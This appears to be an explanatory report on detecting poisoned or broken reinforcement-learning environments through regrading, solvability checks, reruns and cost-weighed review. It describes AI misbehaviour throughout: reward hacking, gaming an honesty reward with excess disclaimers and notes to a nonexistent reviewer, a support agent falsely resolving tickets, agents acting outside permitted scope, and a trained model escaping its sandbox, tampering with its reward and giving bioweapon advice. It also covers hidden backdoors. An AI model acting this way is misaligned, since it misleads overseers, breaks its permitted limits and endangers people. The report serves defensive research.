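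Of these patches, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case that the bug report described. A language-model review classified about a third of that group, or 6.9% of all 873, as wrong fixes. More than half of the group differed only in harmless ways, such as ordering or formatting. Writing the scripts cost $45.88 in model calls, or about five cents per patch, not counting the work of building the system.

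Running code is more reliable than asking a model to judge it. Rajan was able to run the new test in 42 cases where a language-model judge had concluded that it would block a known exploit. The judge was wrong in 16 of them. Rajan also asked a model to write incorrect patches that would pass the tests. When the model couldn't see the reference solution, 31% of its passing "exploits" were correct fixes. A reviewer who assumes that every unexpected pass is a cheat would mislabel correct fixes like these.

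If the independent grader also shows a jump, the model has probably learned to do the task. If it rejects the successes after the jump, the model has learned something that the original grader wrongly accepts. If it accepts many of the failures before the jump, the model could already do the task, and the jump marks when it learned to meet the original grader's requirements. *EnvOS* (2026) reports six cases in which graders rejected correct behaviour because they required exact strings. The researchers corrected the graders and rescored the saved rollouts.

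Regrading doesn't rule out poison. Working code with a hidden security hole will pass any grader that tests only whether the code works.

### Confirming that the task has a solution

Two quick runs can expose a badly broken task. The reference solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) requires both results before using a test task, and has a separate AI agent look for shortcuts that the two runs can miss. If doing nothing now earns a reward on a task that was stuck at zero, the environment or grader has probably changed since the plateau.

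A passing reference solution doesn't show that anyone could find a solution from the prompt. The hidden tests may require a particular name or value that the prompt never mentions. Dan and colleagues classified this kind of defect as the main one in 141 of 731 tasks. To check a rewritten prompt, they gave it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They released the new version only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

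If the engineer solves the task honestly, then an honest solution is possible, although the model may have passed in some other way. One failure is only weak evidence that no honest solution exists, since the engineer may simply have found the task hard. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a collection of interactive puzzles meant to be easy for people, uses a stricter check in which ten people attempt each environment and at least two must solve it completely and independently. For a programming task that takes an expert a day, ten attempts could easily cost more than the task did.

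Solvability matters because a lasting jump on a task with no legitimate solution can't come from honest learning. Anthropic gives a related reason for checking solvability in security evaluations. Agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it, including actions outside the permitted scope.

### Retraining from an earlier checkpoint

Engineers can also reload a checkpoint from before the jump and repeat the training with a new random seed. If the jump recurs, its cause is probably something stable in the task, the model or the rest of the training mixture. The model could be learning a legitimate skill or an exploit that is easy to find.

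A jump that doesn't recur may still have been natural, because clean tasks also behave differently from run to run. In the replays by Zhu and colleagues, even the random sampling of rollouts affected which prompts gained a first success. The counts that Chakma and colleagues report for hard mathematics prompts give a rough idea of how large this variation is. They imply that a prompt that earned some reward in one run had a 21% to 31% chance of earning none in another.

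Suppose a quarter of clean jumps fail to recur. Poisoned jumps may also fail to recur, since on the easier problem set used by Wong and colleagues, the model learned to exploit the loophole in only six of ten runs. If 40% of poisoned jumps fail to recur, a failed rerun raises the probability of poisoning from 3.5% to about 5.5%. Even if poisoned jumps never recurred, it would rise to only 13%.

Some apparent failures to recur are measurement errors. Chakma and colleagues tested the same checkpoint twice, with 32 rollouts per prompt each time, and listed the hard prompts. The two lists differed about 81% as much as lists from separately trained models. Differences in software can also make the comparison unreliable. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's guide to this kind of training, Verma (2026) advises suspecting the program that generates the rollouts when curves stop reproducing.

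Repeating the training with and without the flagged task, using several seeds for each, would be more informative. If the model behaves harmfully elsewhere only when the task is included, the task is very likely responsible. But the engineers must know which behaviour to test for, and a backdoor that responds only to an unknown phrase could go unnoticed.

None of these checks can establish that someone meant to cause harm. To establish intent, investigators need to know who changed the task, when they changed it, and whether other tasks from the same supplier contain a similar alteration.

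### Anthropic's review and its dismissed flags

Anthropic's post of 31 August 2026 describes a review system that could not keep up with new environments. Over several model generations, a few classifiers had grown into automated checks on every environment before and during each training run. But a person still had to rule on each flagged environment, and by spring 2026 reward hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than the company could deal with them.

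The month-long freeze in April stopped all changes to the production environments. Anthropic used the time to rebuild the review process, while the teams responsible for the environments tested and repaired them. The flagged environments, over 10% of the mix, each needed repair and a new certification before entering another training run.

Anthropic doesn't say how often its reviewers wrongly dismissed correct flags, or why. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and expects that working more closely with the environments' owners will make its alarms more precise.

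These flags pointed to genuine faults (reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration), so the 10% is not a false-positive rate. It is also not an estimate of sabotage, because Anthropic does not report finding a poisoned environment.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Where the post describes the evidence behind a decision in detail, that evidence came from the model's writing. The post doesn't mention reward curves, so it's unclear whether Anthropic also monitors them or how well that would work.

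### Review, discard or keep?

Barber and Denain report prices that allow a rough comparison of the costs. A task usually sells for $200 to $2,000, and they quote an estimate by Mechanize that training on it uses about $2,400 of computing. Mechanize sells training tasks and argues that laboratories should pay more for good ones.

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) explain how Mechanize arrived at $2,400 per task. They assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per training run, and that a laboratory would use each task five times. The attempt length was a forecast for a year ahead, since typical attempts were then about 100,000 tokens long. They attribute the figure of 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports 16, which would reduce the total to $600.

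In the work by Dan and colleagues, automated audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flags, or about two hours per task. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, a review costs about $200. The table applies these figures to the 517 alarms in the example, treating each environment as a single task.

| Response to all 517 alarms | Direct cost | 499 clean tasks | 18 poisoned tasks |
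|---|---|---|---|
| Review each one | about $103,000 | Stay | Removed, if the reviewers recognise them |
| Discard without review | $103,000 to $1,034,000 to replace | Lost | Removed |
| Keep without review | about $43,000 of computing spent on poisoned tasks | Stay | Stay |

The table leaves out the harm that poison does, which is the only reason keeping everything looks cheapest. Reviewing costs about $5,700 for each poisoned task among the alarms, so it is worthwhile if removing one prevents more than $5,700 of damage. Discarding a $200 task costs no more than reviewing it, but reviewing a $2,000 task costs a tenth as much as discarding it.

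Reviews can also pay for themselves by finding broken tasks. If a broken task wastes all $2,400 of its computing, a $200 review breaks even when about 8% of flagged tasks are broken. At the lower figure of $600, it breaks even at 33%. In the work by Dan and colleagues, the flags did not hold up for only 45 of the 200 tasks, so reviewing them would have been worthwhile at either figure. However, those flags came from examining the tasks and the agents' failures, not from reward curves.

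Retraining is far more expensive. At the 32 tasks per step that DeepSeek used, repeating 100 steps takes 3,200 groups of rollouts, which cost about $1.5 million at $480 per group. With 16 rollouts per group instead of 64, the cost is still $384,000. A laboratory could not retrain for hundreds of alarms separately, although one rerun can test several flagged tasks together.

### Losing trust, and losing hard tasks

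With about 28 false alarms for every correct one, reviewers may start to expect every alarm to be false. If they then wrongly dismiss a fifth of the correct alarms, only 14 of the 18 poisoned tasks are removed. Dan and colleagues used a procedure that makes careless dismissal harder. Engineers recorded whether each claim held fully, partly or not at all, and cited the relevant file and line. High-priority flags also received a second independent review.

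These records can show which alarms deserve less trust. Of the 45 tasks that were wrongly flagged, 26 had been flagged for giving away the solution. A laboratory could keep similar records for jumps from near zero and adjust the rule that flags them, without trusting its other alarms any less.

Discarding every flagged task would remove many that the model had only just become able to learn, and these may also prepare it for harder ones. In the theory of Huang, Wen and colleagues, wider gaps in difficulty lead to longer plateaus, so removing tasks of intermediate difficulty could keep reward on harder tasks near zero for longer and produce more late jumps.

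The loss might be small in practice. Chakma and colleagues compared two rules for removing hard prompts. One removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other removed 27.6%. After five runs with each rule, the models differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy on new problems. The experiment was not sensitive enough to show that the rules were equally good, and it used a very small model on mathematics problems.

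### When a bad environment stays in

A faulty environment can waste computing and also teach an agent the wrong behavior. Auriel W gives the example of a customer-support agent that earns reward whenever a ticket changes from "open" to "resolved". The agent learns to click "resolve" even when the customer still has the problem.

Anthropic tested how far such effects can spread by training a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other computer systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models behaved better in the same cybersecurity simulations.

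This experiment shows that exploitable environments left in training can cause harm well beyond the tasks themselves. It didn't involve deliberate poison, though, and because it concentrated on exploitable environments, it doesn't show how much damage one of them would do among thousands of sound ones.

Harmful behaviour can also be hard to trace to its source. In its later assessment, Anthropic searched its models' training for the origin of the biased reasoning in one of the incidents and could not find a single root cause. Investigating a suspicious task early may be much easier than searching the whole training mixture afterwards.

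A laboratory can suspend a flagged task during the investigation instead of deleting it or continuing to train on it. If the pass rate has already reached 100%, suspending the task sacrifices almost nothing in the current run, because a group in which every rollout passes provides no learning signal in GRPO. Suspending a task on which the model is still improving sacrifices more learning, so reviewers should check those tasks first.
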